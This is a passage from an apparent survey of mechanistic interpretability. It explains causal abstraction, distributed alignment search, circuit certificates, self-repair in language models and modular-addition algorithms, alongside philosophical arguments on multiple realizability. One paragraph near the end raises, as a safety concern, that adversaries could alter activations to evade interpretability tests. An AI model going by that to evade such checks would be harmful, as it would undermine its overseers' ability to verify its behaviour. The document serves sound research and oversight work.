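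To measure how close a match is, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues ask a researcher to make three choices: how to compare two states, which interventions to test and how often, and how to combine the results into one number. These choices can change how faithful an explanation appears. One of their examples compares the last digit of a sum with the sum of the last digits. For 14 + 13, both are 7. For 17 + 15, the last digit is 2 but the sum of the last digits is 12. Of the hundred possible pairs of last digits, 45 add up to ten or more, and each of these gives an error of 10. Across all hundred pairs, the average error is 4.5, the worst error is 10, and the two agree 55 percent of the time. Beckers and colleagues use the worst case, which suits someone who cannot tolerate any large error. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues think the right measure depends on the situation. For example, safety might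 require a perfectly faithful explanation on some inputs but not on others.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. It compares only the final outputs, so it tests an intermediate variable only through that variable's effect on the output. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains, a perfect score for all variables indicates that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network and the algorithm. In practice, researchers test a sample of the swaps.

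We can calculate the IIA of the unused-comparison description by hand. The description predicts that replacing h1 and h2 never changes the answer, but the answer changes whenever the first pair matches in one of the two inputs and differs in the other. This happens in 128 of the 256 combinations, so the IIA is 50 percent, which is what we would expect from guessing between two possible answers.

The score also depends on how the researcher picks the donors. The unused-comparison description would score 100 percent if the first pair always matched in both inputs or differed in both, and zero if the pair always matched in one input and differed in the other. A reported IIA therefore means little unless we know which swaps were used and what a guess would have scored.

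### Chains of descriptions

Rubenstein and colleagues proved that exact transformations are transitive. If a circuit is an exact transformation of a network, and an algorithm is an exact transformation of the circuit, then the algorithm is also an exact transformation of the network and does not need a separate test against it. To see why, suppose we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into a state of the circuit. Because the circuit is an exact transformation of the network, it reaches the same state under the translated intervention. We can then translate both this state and the circuit's intervention into those of the algorithm, and the algorithm will reach the translated state under the translated intervention because it is an exact transformation of the circuit.

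For example, suppose the equality network had an extra unit in its first hidden layer that computed something from the inputs but had only zero outgoing weights. The full set of weights would describe this enlarged network completely. Dropping the extra unit would give a circuit, the network we have been using. Grouping the circuit's units would give the two-comparison algorithm, and dropping B1 and B2 would give a model with only inputs and an answer. Each step is exact, so all four descriptions are exact for the enlarged network, although each contains less detail than the one before.

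A researcher can test an algorithm against a network by testing a circuit against the network and then the algorithm against the circuit, but only if the two tests fit together. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that two exact transformations combine when the composition of their maps is defined. Suppose a researcher tests the circuit against the network only by replacing whole layers, then tests the algorithm against the circuit by replacing pairs of units. The first test never replaced pairs of units, so the two tests don't yet connect the algorithm's predictions to the network.

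Errors can accumulate when matches are partial. If a circuit disagrees with the network on at most 10 percent of swaps, and an algorithm disagrees with the circuit on at most 10 percent of the same swaps after translation, the algorithm can disagree with the network on at most 20 percent. This is because the algorithm agrees with the network on any swap where it agrees with the circuit and the circuit agrees with the network. For a chain of ten such comparisons, the limit would be 100 percent, which rules out nothing.

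### Why trained networks needed a rotation

Single units were convenient parts to match in the equality network because someone had chosen the weights to make them so. Researchers have known since the 1980s that trained networks, by contrast, tend to spread each piece of information over many neurons, and that one neuron often helps to encode several pieces. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) showed how this can make a correct algorithm look wrong in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

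Their example is a network with two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, which answers yes only if both are 1. It has two hidden units:

- h1 = 0.94 × p − 0.34 × q
- h2 = 0.34 × p + 0.94 × q

The network answers yes if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores p and q separately and checks whether both are 1. Suppose we match h1 to p and h2 to q, then run the network on p = 0, q = 1 but replace h1 with its value from the donor input p = 1, q = 1. The algorithm now has 1 for both variables, so it predicts yes. In the network, h1 is 0.60 and h2 is 0.94, which add up to 1.54, so the answer is no and the algorithm appears to be wrong.

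The two hidden units do hold p and q, but the weights have rotated the point (p, q) by 20 degrees to give (h1, h2). Rotating the axes by the same angle gives two new coordinates that are exactly p and q. Swapping the first new coordinate, instead of h1, changes the point to p = 1, q = 1. When we convert it back, h1 + h2 is 1.88 and the network answers yes. With this change of coordinates, and no change to the network, the algorithm predicts the result of every swap correctly.

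With h1 and h2 as the parts, the algorithm would still have predicted 15 of the 16 possible swaps of h1, or 94 percent. A high but imperfect IIA may therefore mean that the researcher has the right algorithm but the wrong parts. We cannot determine whether this has happened from the score alone.

In a network with hundreds of neurons per layer, nobody can find the right rotation by inspection. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds one by training. A researcher starts with a proposed algorithm, picks a layer and decides how many coordinates to allow for each of the algorithm's variables. The method then repeats the following steps:

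1. Run the network on a base input and a donor input, and rotate the layer's activations in both runs.
2. Replace the chosen coordinates in the base run with those from the donor, rotate the result back and finish the run.
3. Compare the output with the one that the algorithm predicts, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the mismatch.

Training adjusts only the rotation, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. A later version, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied to the language model Alpaca, also learns how many coordinates to use for each variable.

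Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network on the pairs task, using random lists of numbers as objects, until it answered perfectly even on objects not used in training. They then compared three descriptions of its first layer. The table below gives the best IIA for each, first with DAS and then with two methods that match variables to groups of neurons without a learned rotation. Chance is about 0.5.

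| Description | DAS | Search over groups of neurons | Neurons closest to the DAS result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First comparison only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Without a rotation, the researchers would probably have rejected the two-comparison algorithm. The high score for the first comparison alone is expected, because dropping one comparison from a correct two-comparison algorithm leaves a correct but less detailed description. The low score for the first object's identity shows that DAS did not make every proposal fit this network.

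The scores come from the same data that trained the rotation, and each is the best of three attempts, so they may be somewhat too high. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which answered at chance. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because the search then had many more random structures to choose from. A high score is thus better evidence when the search had fewer structures to choose from.

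In the network trained on the pairs task, they also tried to split the rotated coordinates that held the first comparison into smaller parts that held the objects themselves. The split scored only about 0.5, which suggests that the network stores whether the two objects are the same but not which objects they are.

They got a different result from BERT, an early language model, after further training it on pairs of sentences that differed by one word. The model had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". If the sentences contain "not", the relation reverses. Their algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word implies the second, as "taxi" implies "car". At layer 9, this algorithm reached an IIA of 1.00. But the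 part matched to the relation between the words could be split into two, one for each word, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98, so BERT seemed to store the two words rather than the relation.

The algorithm is still a faithful description at the coarser level. The two words determine the relation, so merging values takes us from a description with two words to one with the relation, just as it took us from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to "different". Someone who concluded from the algorithm that BERT computes the relation by layer 9 and then discards the words would be making a claim about a finer level, and the further test is evidence against that claim.

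A rotation can also make a failing description of the equality network pass. We can treat the sum and difference of h1 and h2 as the parts, which amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. The sum is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it differs. The difference, h1 − h2, is 0 if the pair matches and either 1 or −1 if it differs, so it also holds the result of the comparison. But the next layer uses only the sum. If we match B1 in the unused-comparison description to the difference, swaps never change the network's answer, so the description passes every test.

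The network represents the first comparison in two forms, one that affects its output and one that doesn't, so the two descriptions are about different parts of the network. Whether a description passes therefore depends on the alignment map as well as the algorithm. Some of these swaps also complicate the test by producing states such as h1 = 0.5 and h2 = −0.5, which never occur when the network runs normally.

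Geiger, Harding and Icard build this dependence into their definition. They propose that a network implements an algorithm if we can re-express its activations with a permitted translation so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the result. They leave open which translations to permit. Rotations are a modest choice, since they only change the axes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with any invertible function in place of the rotation, and a flexible enough function may make almost any algorithm fit.

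## One algorithm, many different circuits

Under the definition that Geiger, Harding and Icard propose, any number of networks can implement the same algorithm. For example, the small network that outputs the larger of x and y has a single neuron with weights 1 and −1, and it adds the neuron's activation to y. We can make a second implementation by replacing that neuron with two neurons, each with weights ½ and −½, and adding both activations to y. On the inputs 5 and 3, each new neuron has an activation of 1, so the output is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, the same as before.

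Both networks use the same algorithm, which finds how far x exceeds y and then adds y. The original network stores the intermediate result in one neuron, and the new one splits it between two. When we earlier put the neuron's value from a run on 7 and 3 into a run on 5 and 3, the original network output 7, as expected from this algorithm. The new network also outputs 7 when we replace both of its neurons, but only 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 when we replace one.

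Philosophers call this multiple realizability, meaning that different lower-level structures can implement the same higher-level state or algorithm. They developed the idea to argue about minds and brains, and the same arguments bear on how much we can learn about one network from an explanation of another.

### Hunger in an octopus

An identity theory popular among philosophers in the 1960s held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, just as the temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules. Putnam (1975) objected to this theory in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967. If pain is a physical-chemical state, then mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be able to be in that state, and any creature that can be in it must be able to feel pain. Putnam admitted that such a state might exist, since octopuses and mammals evolved almost identical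 eye structures from different kinds of cells. But the theory covers every psychological state, so it would be false if even one state that mammals and octopuses share, such as hunger, had a different physical basis in each. He thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that there was such a state.

Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state. Such a state is defined by a table that gives, for each state and input, the probability of each next state and output, but does not specify what the states are made of. He used the term "Description" for any true statement that a system has states related as in such a table, and noted that one system can have many Descriptions.

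Fodor (1974) extended the argument beyond psychology in *Special Sciences*. His example was Gresham's law in economics, usually summarized as "bad money drives out good". Every monetary exchange is a physical event, but some involve strings of shell beads, some dollar bills and some a signature on a check. To reduce the law to physics, we would need a bridge law that matches monetary exchanges with one kind of physical event. The only physical description that covers them all is a long list joined by "or", and Fodor saw no chance that such a list would appear in a law of physics.

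The small networks fit his pattern. We could split the original neuron into two parts or a hundred, and "finds how far x exceeds y" would still be true of every version. No single description in terms of neurons would cover them all.

### Coarse minds and fine brains

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, reached a conclusion that conflicts with Fodor's view. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains, Kim argued that sciences sort things into kinds by what they can cause, and that each instance of a mental state can cause exactly what the physical state behind it can cause. If those physical states differ in what they can cause, the instances belong to different kinds, and "pain" does not name a single scientific kind. Kim allowed for local reductions, which match a mental state with a physical one within a particular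 type of structure. David Lewis had earlier made a similar move using the example of a lottery, where "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" no longer conflict once we add "this week" to one and "last week" to the other.

Applied to networks, Kim's argument would require a separate explanation for each type of circuit. Setting a single neuron to zero does affect the two small networks differently. On inputs 5 and 3, the output falls to 3 in the original and to 4 in the one with two copies. But if we intervene on the difference itself, by setting everything that holds it, the networks respond identically. What a state can cause therefore seems to depend on which interventions we count, and Kim's argument is weaker for anyone who counts interventions on the coarser variable. McClamrock's *Emergence Unscathed* also rejects Kim's claim that multiple realizability would disqualify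 psychological kinds from science.

Another objection is that the examples don't show multiple realization at all. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (a 1997 conference paper, developed into a 1999 journal article), Bechtel and Mundale argued that philosophers compare minds at a coarse grain and brains at a fine one. Humans and octopuses share hunger only if we ignore what they eat and how they look for it. If we ignore as much detail about brains, we find similarities there too. Neuroscientists routinely compare brains this way. Korbinian Brodmann, who mapped the cortex in the early twentieth century, studied 55 species and gave the same numbers to areas he judged equivalent. If minds and brains are described at the same grain, Bechtel and Mundale expect mental and neural states to match one to one.

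This objection is about levels of description, because choosing a grain means choosing units. If we describe the parts of the small networks coarsely, each network has a group of neurons that holds the difference between x and y, so the circuits are the same. If we describe the steps finely, the original computes the difference once, while the other computes half of it twice and adds the halves, so the algorithms differ. We get one algorithm and two circuits only if we describe the steps coarsely and the parts finely.

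That mismatch in grain was a mistake in the argument Bechtel and Mundale attacked, which used it to conclude that neuroscience has little to offer psychology. It seems harmless when a claim about a network states both grains, since an algorithm is supposed to leave out detail that a circuit includes. It becomes a problem when someone claims that two networks work "the same way" without saying in which units. Bechtel and Mundale also argued that the right grain depends on the purpose of the comparison.

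The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro went further, arguing that a steel corkscrew and an aluminum one do not realize "corkscrew" in different ways, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull corks. If two devices do differ in the properties that matter, he argued, they will have little in common beyond dull truths, such as that every mousetrap can catch mice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes this argument. Splitting a neuron in half seems similar to changing the metal. The school and parallel methods of addition differ in ways that matter, and at a fine grain they mainly share the fact that they add. The interesting cases for interpretability lie between these two, where networks share some intermediate steps but not all.

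### Learning the rules from the pieces

Studying one circuit may still be a good way to find an algorithm that many circuits could implement. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, separate two claims that philosophers often conflate. Ontological autonomy means that we cannot identify psychological states with any one kind of physical state. Methodological autonomy means that researchers can and must study the mind without studying the brain. They accept that multiple realizability supports the first claim but argue that it does not support the second.

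Their example is chess, which people can play with plastic pieces, coconuts in the sand or a computer program. Someone who knows the rules learns nothing about strategy from the shape of the pawns, but someone working out the rules by watching can learn a lot from it, because eight identical pieces in the front row probably all move the same way. That clue might be missing with coconuts, but it is still useful on an ordinary board.

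A researcher who opens a trained network usually has no rulebook. McGrath and Russin use this point against Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks might merely implement the symbolic processes that psychologists had already described. McGrath and Russin reply that an implementation can be informative because the existing descriptions are seldom complete, and a network that implements one may show which of its details are wrong.

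### Equal accuracy, different circuits

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much circuits vary in practice by finding the smallest number of network parts one has to swap to swap a piece of information. They call this number the circuit size.

The smaller test used thirty recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry their activations forward. Each had six hidden units and had learned to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. In the interchange intervention, a network reads three digits, has some of its hidden values replaced with those from a run on three other digits, and then reads three more. Suppose the first run begins 1, 0, 0, the donor run begins 1, 1, 0, and both continue 0, 1, 0. Without the swap, the network counts two 1s and answers "even". If the swapped units carry the odd-or-even information,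 the network should add the last 1 to the donor's even count and answer "odd".

There are 512 combinations of first, donor and final digits, so the researchers could calculate exactly how often each set of units passed. All thirty networks solved the original task perfectly, but at a 90 percent threshold, the smallest sufficient set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

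The next experiments used six language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small. One was OpenAI's own, and the other five shared a training recipe and differed only in the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. The task, indirect-object identification, is to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that has appeared only once. The donor sentence repeats Mary instead, so its answer is John. A swap of attention heads at the last token succeeds if the model then scores the donor's answer higher.

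For each model, the table gives the success rate of the best set of each size drawn from its 14 most influential heads. The last column lists the layers, numbered 0 to 11, of the heads in the smallest set with a success rate above 90 percent.

| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Layers of smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | 7% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7, 8, 8 |
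| Seed 21 | 42% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8, 10 |
| Seed 49 | 38% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8, 10 |
| Seed 81 | 48% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8, 10 |
| Seed 343 | 31% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8, 10 |
| Seed 777 | 29% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8, 9 |

All six models answer between 98.9 and 99.8 percent of prompts correctly, but GPT-2 small needs three attention heads and the other five models need two each. A check of all 144 heads found no sufficient pair in GPT-2 small and exactly one in each of the others.

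These counts depend on the threshold. If we raise it from 90 to 91 percent, GPT-2 small needs four of these heads, and seeds 49 and 343 need three. At 95 percent, models that differ only in their seed still need different numbers of heads. GPT-2 small needs more heads than any of the other models at all three thresholds, so that difference is less sensitive to the threshold than the exact counts are.

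The number of different circuits also depends on how finely we describe them. At the level of individual heads, the five seed models have five different circuits. At the level of layers, they look much alike, with one head in layer 8 and another one or two layers later, though GPT-2 small remains the exception. Bechtel and Mundale would advise deciding which comparison we want before counting circuits.

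### The price of a claim about a circuit

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so a claim about a language model's circuit rests on a sample even when all the weights are public. Researchers usually test a circuit on a batch of prompts and judge it by the average result. He, Wu and colleagues found that claims that were false by half a percentage point passed this test 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time with 2,000.

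Their alternative is a certificate, a rule that can stop after any intervention and assert a claim. If the claim is false, the chance that the rule ever asserts it is at most α, which they set to 0.05. They proved that a certificate sure to assert a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D*

interventions, where the logarithm is the natural one. D* is the information distance, the average amount of evidence that one intervention provides for distinguishing the actual network from the most similar network in which the claim is false.

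We can work this out for the claim that swapping a certain set of units succeeds more than 90 percent of the time, when the true rate is 94 percent. The most similar network for which the claim is false has a rate of exactly 90 percent. Successes are slightly more likely in the actual network and failures are less likely, so the average evidence per intervention is 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 × ln(0.06/0.10), or about 0.0102. With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3.00, and dividing this by the average evidence gives roughly 290 interventions. The certificate built for such claims needed about 1,300 in a recurrent network with this gap.

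The bound roughly quadruples each time the gap between the true rate and the threshold halves. It is about 1,260 interventions for a rate of 92 percent and 5,230 for 91 percent. This is why the claim that two heads suffice in the seed 81 model took a median of 391 interventions, while the claim that three suffice in GPT-2 small, where the best set barely passes the threshold, took about 94,000. Circuit sizes reported as whole numbers do not show this difference.

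If D* is zero, no amount of data can tell two networks apart. This is the case for anyone who sees only the inputs and outputs of two networks that behave identically. He, Wu and colleagues built such a pair while applying their theory to a measure that some theorists link to consciousness. Recording a single internal unit distinguished the two networks with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

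The number of interventions needed also depends on the form of the claim. One passing set of three heads is enough to show that at most three suffice, but showing that no pair suffices requires evidence against every pair. In the language models tested, that took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions, compared with about a thousand to rule out all single heads.

The researchers then tried the method on seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. A search proposed small sets of heads for each task, and a pilot run estimated how well they worked. Before the first live intervention, the researchers recorded the units (attention heads at the last token), seven thresholds, the candidate sets and the number of interventions they expected each certificate to need. They then certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for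 each. Every certified set also passed its threshold on a fresh sample. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89 percent of the certified claims. The ranges were meant to cover only 80 percent, so they were a little wider than needed.

The result is convincing because the units and thresholds were fixed first. A researcher who chose them afterward could often get the circuit size she wanted. For example, the two half-strength neurons in the small network always have equal activations. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, as in distributed alignment search, one new coordinate holds the whole difference and the circuit size drops from two to one. A certificate protects against an unlucky sample of prompts, but it doesn't establish that attention heads are the right units.

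Circuit size did not consistently increase with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters all recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9 percent accuracy. They needed three, two and three attention heads, respectively.

### Parts that take over

Circuits can also vary within one network. The philosopher Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that multiple realizability "might well begin at home", perhaps even in one person's brain at a single moment. We can build such a network by adding a backup neuron to a later layer of the original small network. The backup subtracts both y and the first neuron's activation from x, replaces a negative result with zero, and adds its activation to the output. In ordinary runs its activation is always 0, because the first neuron has already accounted for any difference. The table shows what happens on the inputs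 5 and 3.

| Intervention | First neuron | Backup | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Set the first neuron to 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Set the backup to 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Give the first neuron its value from 4 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Give both their values from 4 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

A researcher who disabled one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters. Swapping only the first neuron's value is also misleading, because the algorithm predicts 4 but the backup neuron restores 5. The network matches the algorithm only when we control both neurons. The circuit has one neuron if we count only those that compute the result in normal runs, and two if we count those we must hold fixed to change the result.

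McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar effect in language models in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they disabled one attention layer, another compensated. This surprised them because it happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and might therefore lead it to develop backup components.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) followed this up by removing single attention heads, using the full range of text that such models are trained on, and found compensation in many later layers of several models. The repair was imperfect and noisy, and it varied between heads. Part of it came from a small number of neurons that normally erase what earlier parts have written. If such a neuron cancels some of a head's output, removing the head also removes the need to cancel it, so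 the net loss is smaller than the head's own contribution. This mechanism is not a backup that takes over when a head is removed, so the word "repair" need not imply that the network is designed to compensate.

### What carries over to another network

Experiments by He, Wu and colleagues suggest that a circuit found in one network does not reliably carry over to another, even when the two differ only in their random seed. A circuit may also not last through training. In one of the seed models, the circuit size at the 95 percent threshold went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed.

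Their tests each concern one variable, so they don't show that the whole algorithm carries over between networks. For the recurrent networks, that variable is whether the count so far is odd or even, and the thirty networks might update it by different steps. For the language models, the swap at the last token concerns something very close to the answer. A successful swap therefore supports a description nearly as coarse as the trivial model that Pîslar and colleagues used for addition, one that leaves out how the model determines which name appeared twice. Algorithms can differ between networks too, and researchers have debated whether networks trained on modular addition are an example. An explanation of one network is thus a hypothesis about another, and a researcher has to test it there at the level at which she states it.

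Much interpretability research assumes that we can divide a network into causal parts and predict its behavior from them. Some AI safety researchers question this because networks can shift work between parts when someone intervenes, and attackers can alter a network's activations without changing its behavior. They argue that facts about a network's structure may not stay fixed long enough, or predict behavior reliably enough, to support claims about safety, and they expect the problem to grow as models become more capable.

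The best reply is that causal experiments can discover the variety in circuits. The backup neuron follows a rule, and an explanation that includes it predicts every row of the table. The certificates show that researchers can settle some claims about a particular network with an amount of effort they can estimate beforehand, even though its sibling networks have different circuits. McGrath and Russin's chess example supports this reply, because plastic pieces are still informative even though chess can also be played with coconuts.

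This answers the argument for a fixed network and a stated range of inputs. It is less convincing for a network that is still training, since a certificate for one checkpoint does not cover the next. It is weakest when someone deliberately changes the activations to evade a test, because the inputs that matter are then the ones the researcher did not sample.

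## Modular addition described in several ways

Modular addition divides a sum by a fixed number p and keeps only the remainder. On a twelve-hour clock, p is 12 and 8 + 6 = 2. Small networks can learn this task perfectly, and since 2023 researchers have described very similar networks as running one algorithm, two algorithms or a wide variety. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups describe the networks at different levels, but some of it is about what the networks do.

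### The clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. This network is a small version of the architecture behind language models. It soon memorized the training pairs but took about 10,000 passes through the data to become nearly perfect on the rest, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

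The network gives every possible answer c a score and chooses the answer with the highest one. Nanda and colleagues concluded that it computes the scores by placing numbers on a circle. Let w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The steps are:

1. Look up a as the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), and b as the point (cos(wb), sin(wb)).
2. Combine the two points into the point for a + b, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
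3. Give each c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. If k and p share no factor greater than 1, this happens only when c is the remainder of a + b, so the right answer gets the highest score.

We can check this for 8 + 6 on the twelve-hour clock with k = 1, so each hour is 30 degrees. The number 8 is at 240 degrees, or (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 is at 180 degrees, or (−1, 0). The identities give the point (0.5, 0.87), which is at 60 degrees, the position of 2. The score is 1 for 2, 0.87 for 1 and 3, and −1 for 8.

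With p = 113 and a single circle of frequency k = 1, the right answer would score only about 0.0015 higher than its neighbors. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Their waves all peak at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere. A weighted sum of the five waves explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing these frequencies left the network performing no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

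### The pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the clock and asked whether similar networks always learn it. Step 2 multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which attention heads can do. Zhong and colleagues trained one network, with p = 59, whose attention was fixed to treat both inputs equally and so could only add the two points. The network still learned the task.

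In the method called the pizza, the network takes the midpoint of the two numbers' points on the circle. For 8 + 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), which is 0.87 from the center at an angle of 210 degrees, halfway between 240 and 180. The midpoints for 1 + 1 and 0 + 2 are on the opposite side of the center, at 30 degrees. All pairs that add up to 2 modulo 12 have midpoints on this line through the center, while pairs that add up to 3 have theirs on the line from 45 to 225 degrees. The lines mark out thin slices, like those of a pizza, and the network has to determine which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint.

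Opposite sides of the center count as the same, so the network needs absolute values but no multiplication. Two neurons that replace negative results with zero can compute an absolute value, because |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t). The derivation starts by writing the midpoint as

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

Taking absolute values removes the sign. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, subtracting one absolute value from another also doubles the angle. The resulting score is approximately

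|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on a − b and equals the distance of the midpoint from the center.

In the 8 + 6 example, the first coordinate of the combined point is |−0.75| − |−0.43| = 0.32, and a similar formula gives 0.61 for the second. The scores are 0.69 for 2, 0.61 for 3 and 0.58 for 1, so the correct answer still scores highest despite the approximation. If the score formula held exactly, 2 would score 0.87, and 1 and 3 would each score 0.75. The table shows the exact formulas for several pairs that add up to 2.

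| Inputs | Distance of midpoint from center | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 2 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm cannot compute 10 + 4 modulo 12, because the midpoint of 10 and 4 is the center of the circle, which is also the midpoint of 11 and 5, and 11 + 5 has a different answer. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. With p = 59 and k = 1, two inputs that differ by 29 have a factor of only 0.03. On a circle with k = 2, the same inputs have a factor of nearly 1, so a network can use one circle for pairs that another handles poorly.

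### Telling the two apart

Both kinds of network answer perfectly, so Zhong and colleagues compared their scores and internal workings. In one measurement, they changed the points for a and b slightly and compared the effects on the scores. If a score depends only on the sum u + v, a small change to u has the same effect as the same change to v. If it depends on the product u × v, the effects can differ. When u = 2 and v = 5, adding 0.1 to u raises the product by 0.5, but adding 0.1 to v raises it by 0.2. The similarity between the two effects, which they called gradient symmetricity, was 99.37 percent in the network with fixed attention and 33.36 percent in one with ordinary attention.

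They also tested whether the score of the right answer depends on a − b. Their measure, distance irrelevance, is the average variation in this score among pairs with the same difference, divided by its variation over all pairs. It is near 0 if the difference largely determines the score and near 1 if the difference hardly matters. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the other.

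Finally, they kept only some of the circles. With three circles, the network with ordinary attention still answered everything correctly, while the accuracy of the network with fixed attention fell to 91.4 percent. With one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent overall and to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. For each of the three circles they isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75 percent. A formula can therefore explain most of the variance in a network's scores even when it describes the wrong method.

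They then varied how much of its own attention each network could use. Networks changed from pizza to clock as this share increased, and wider networks changed at a higher share. They suggested that some networks in between might use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Many networks used neither method. Only 34 percent of their one-layer transformers placed the numbers on clear circles, and at most 12 percent of the deeper ones did.

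They proved that any symmetric sum of the two points' coordinates contains a factor that depends on a − b, so they identified pizzas by the pattern in the scores rather than by the particular circuit. Networks with different circuits could therefore all count as pizzas, which makes "pizza" itself a fairly coarse description.

### One algorithm after all

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that clocks and pizzas are versions of one procedure, modeled on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us replace addition modulo 15 with two easier additions, modulo 3 and modulo 5. Suppose we want to add 8 and 10. Modulo 3, we get 2 + 1 = 0, so the answer is 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Modulo 5, we get 3 + 0 = 3, so the answer is 3, 8 or 13. The answer is therefore 3, the only number on both lists.

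The theorem does not help with a prime such as 59, which has no smaller factors. But a network can still make a shortlist of numbers that are close together on one of its circles. Take 5 + 6 modulo 7, which is 4. On the circle with k = 2, the neighbors of 4 are 0 and 1, and the clock score is positive only for 0, 1 and 4. On the circle with k = 3, the neighbors of 4 are 2 and 6, and the score is positive only for 2, 4 and 6. Again, only one number, 4, is on both lists. A network adds the scores instead of comparing lists, but the result is the same, because 4 gets a total of 2 and no other number gets more than 0.40.

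A set of numbers with the same remainder, such as 3, 8 and 13, is called a coset. McCracken and colleagues call the shortlists approximate cosets and the procedure the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. They proved that neurons whose inputs follow simple waves are active only on approximate cosets or combinations of them, and that the number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer clearly from the rest grows only with the logarithm of p. The number in trained clocks, pizzas and simpler networks also grew logarithmically. Networks trained under a wide range of settings stayed accurate after the researchers replaced the neurons with fitted waves, although later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves than the first layer.

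They compared this to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of linked points. Programs can run the same search using different data structures. On this view, clocks and pizzas are different circuits for one algorithm, a case of multiple realizability.

A later paper with several of the same researchers goes further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, claim that the circuits are also essentially the same. Their argument starts from the total input to a neuron in the first layer after attention, before the neuron replaces negative values with zero. They model this input as cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ shift the two waves. If the shifts are equal, the total becomes

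(cos(wa) + cos(wb))cos(φ) − (sin(wa) + sin(wb))sin(φ).

The two sums in brackets are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, so every neuron on that circle receives some combination of those coordinates. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons' inputs depend on all four coordinates of the two points. The neurons don't receive the clock's combined point in either case.

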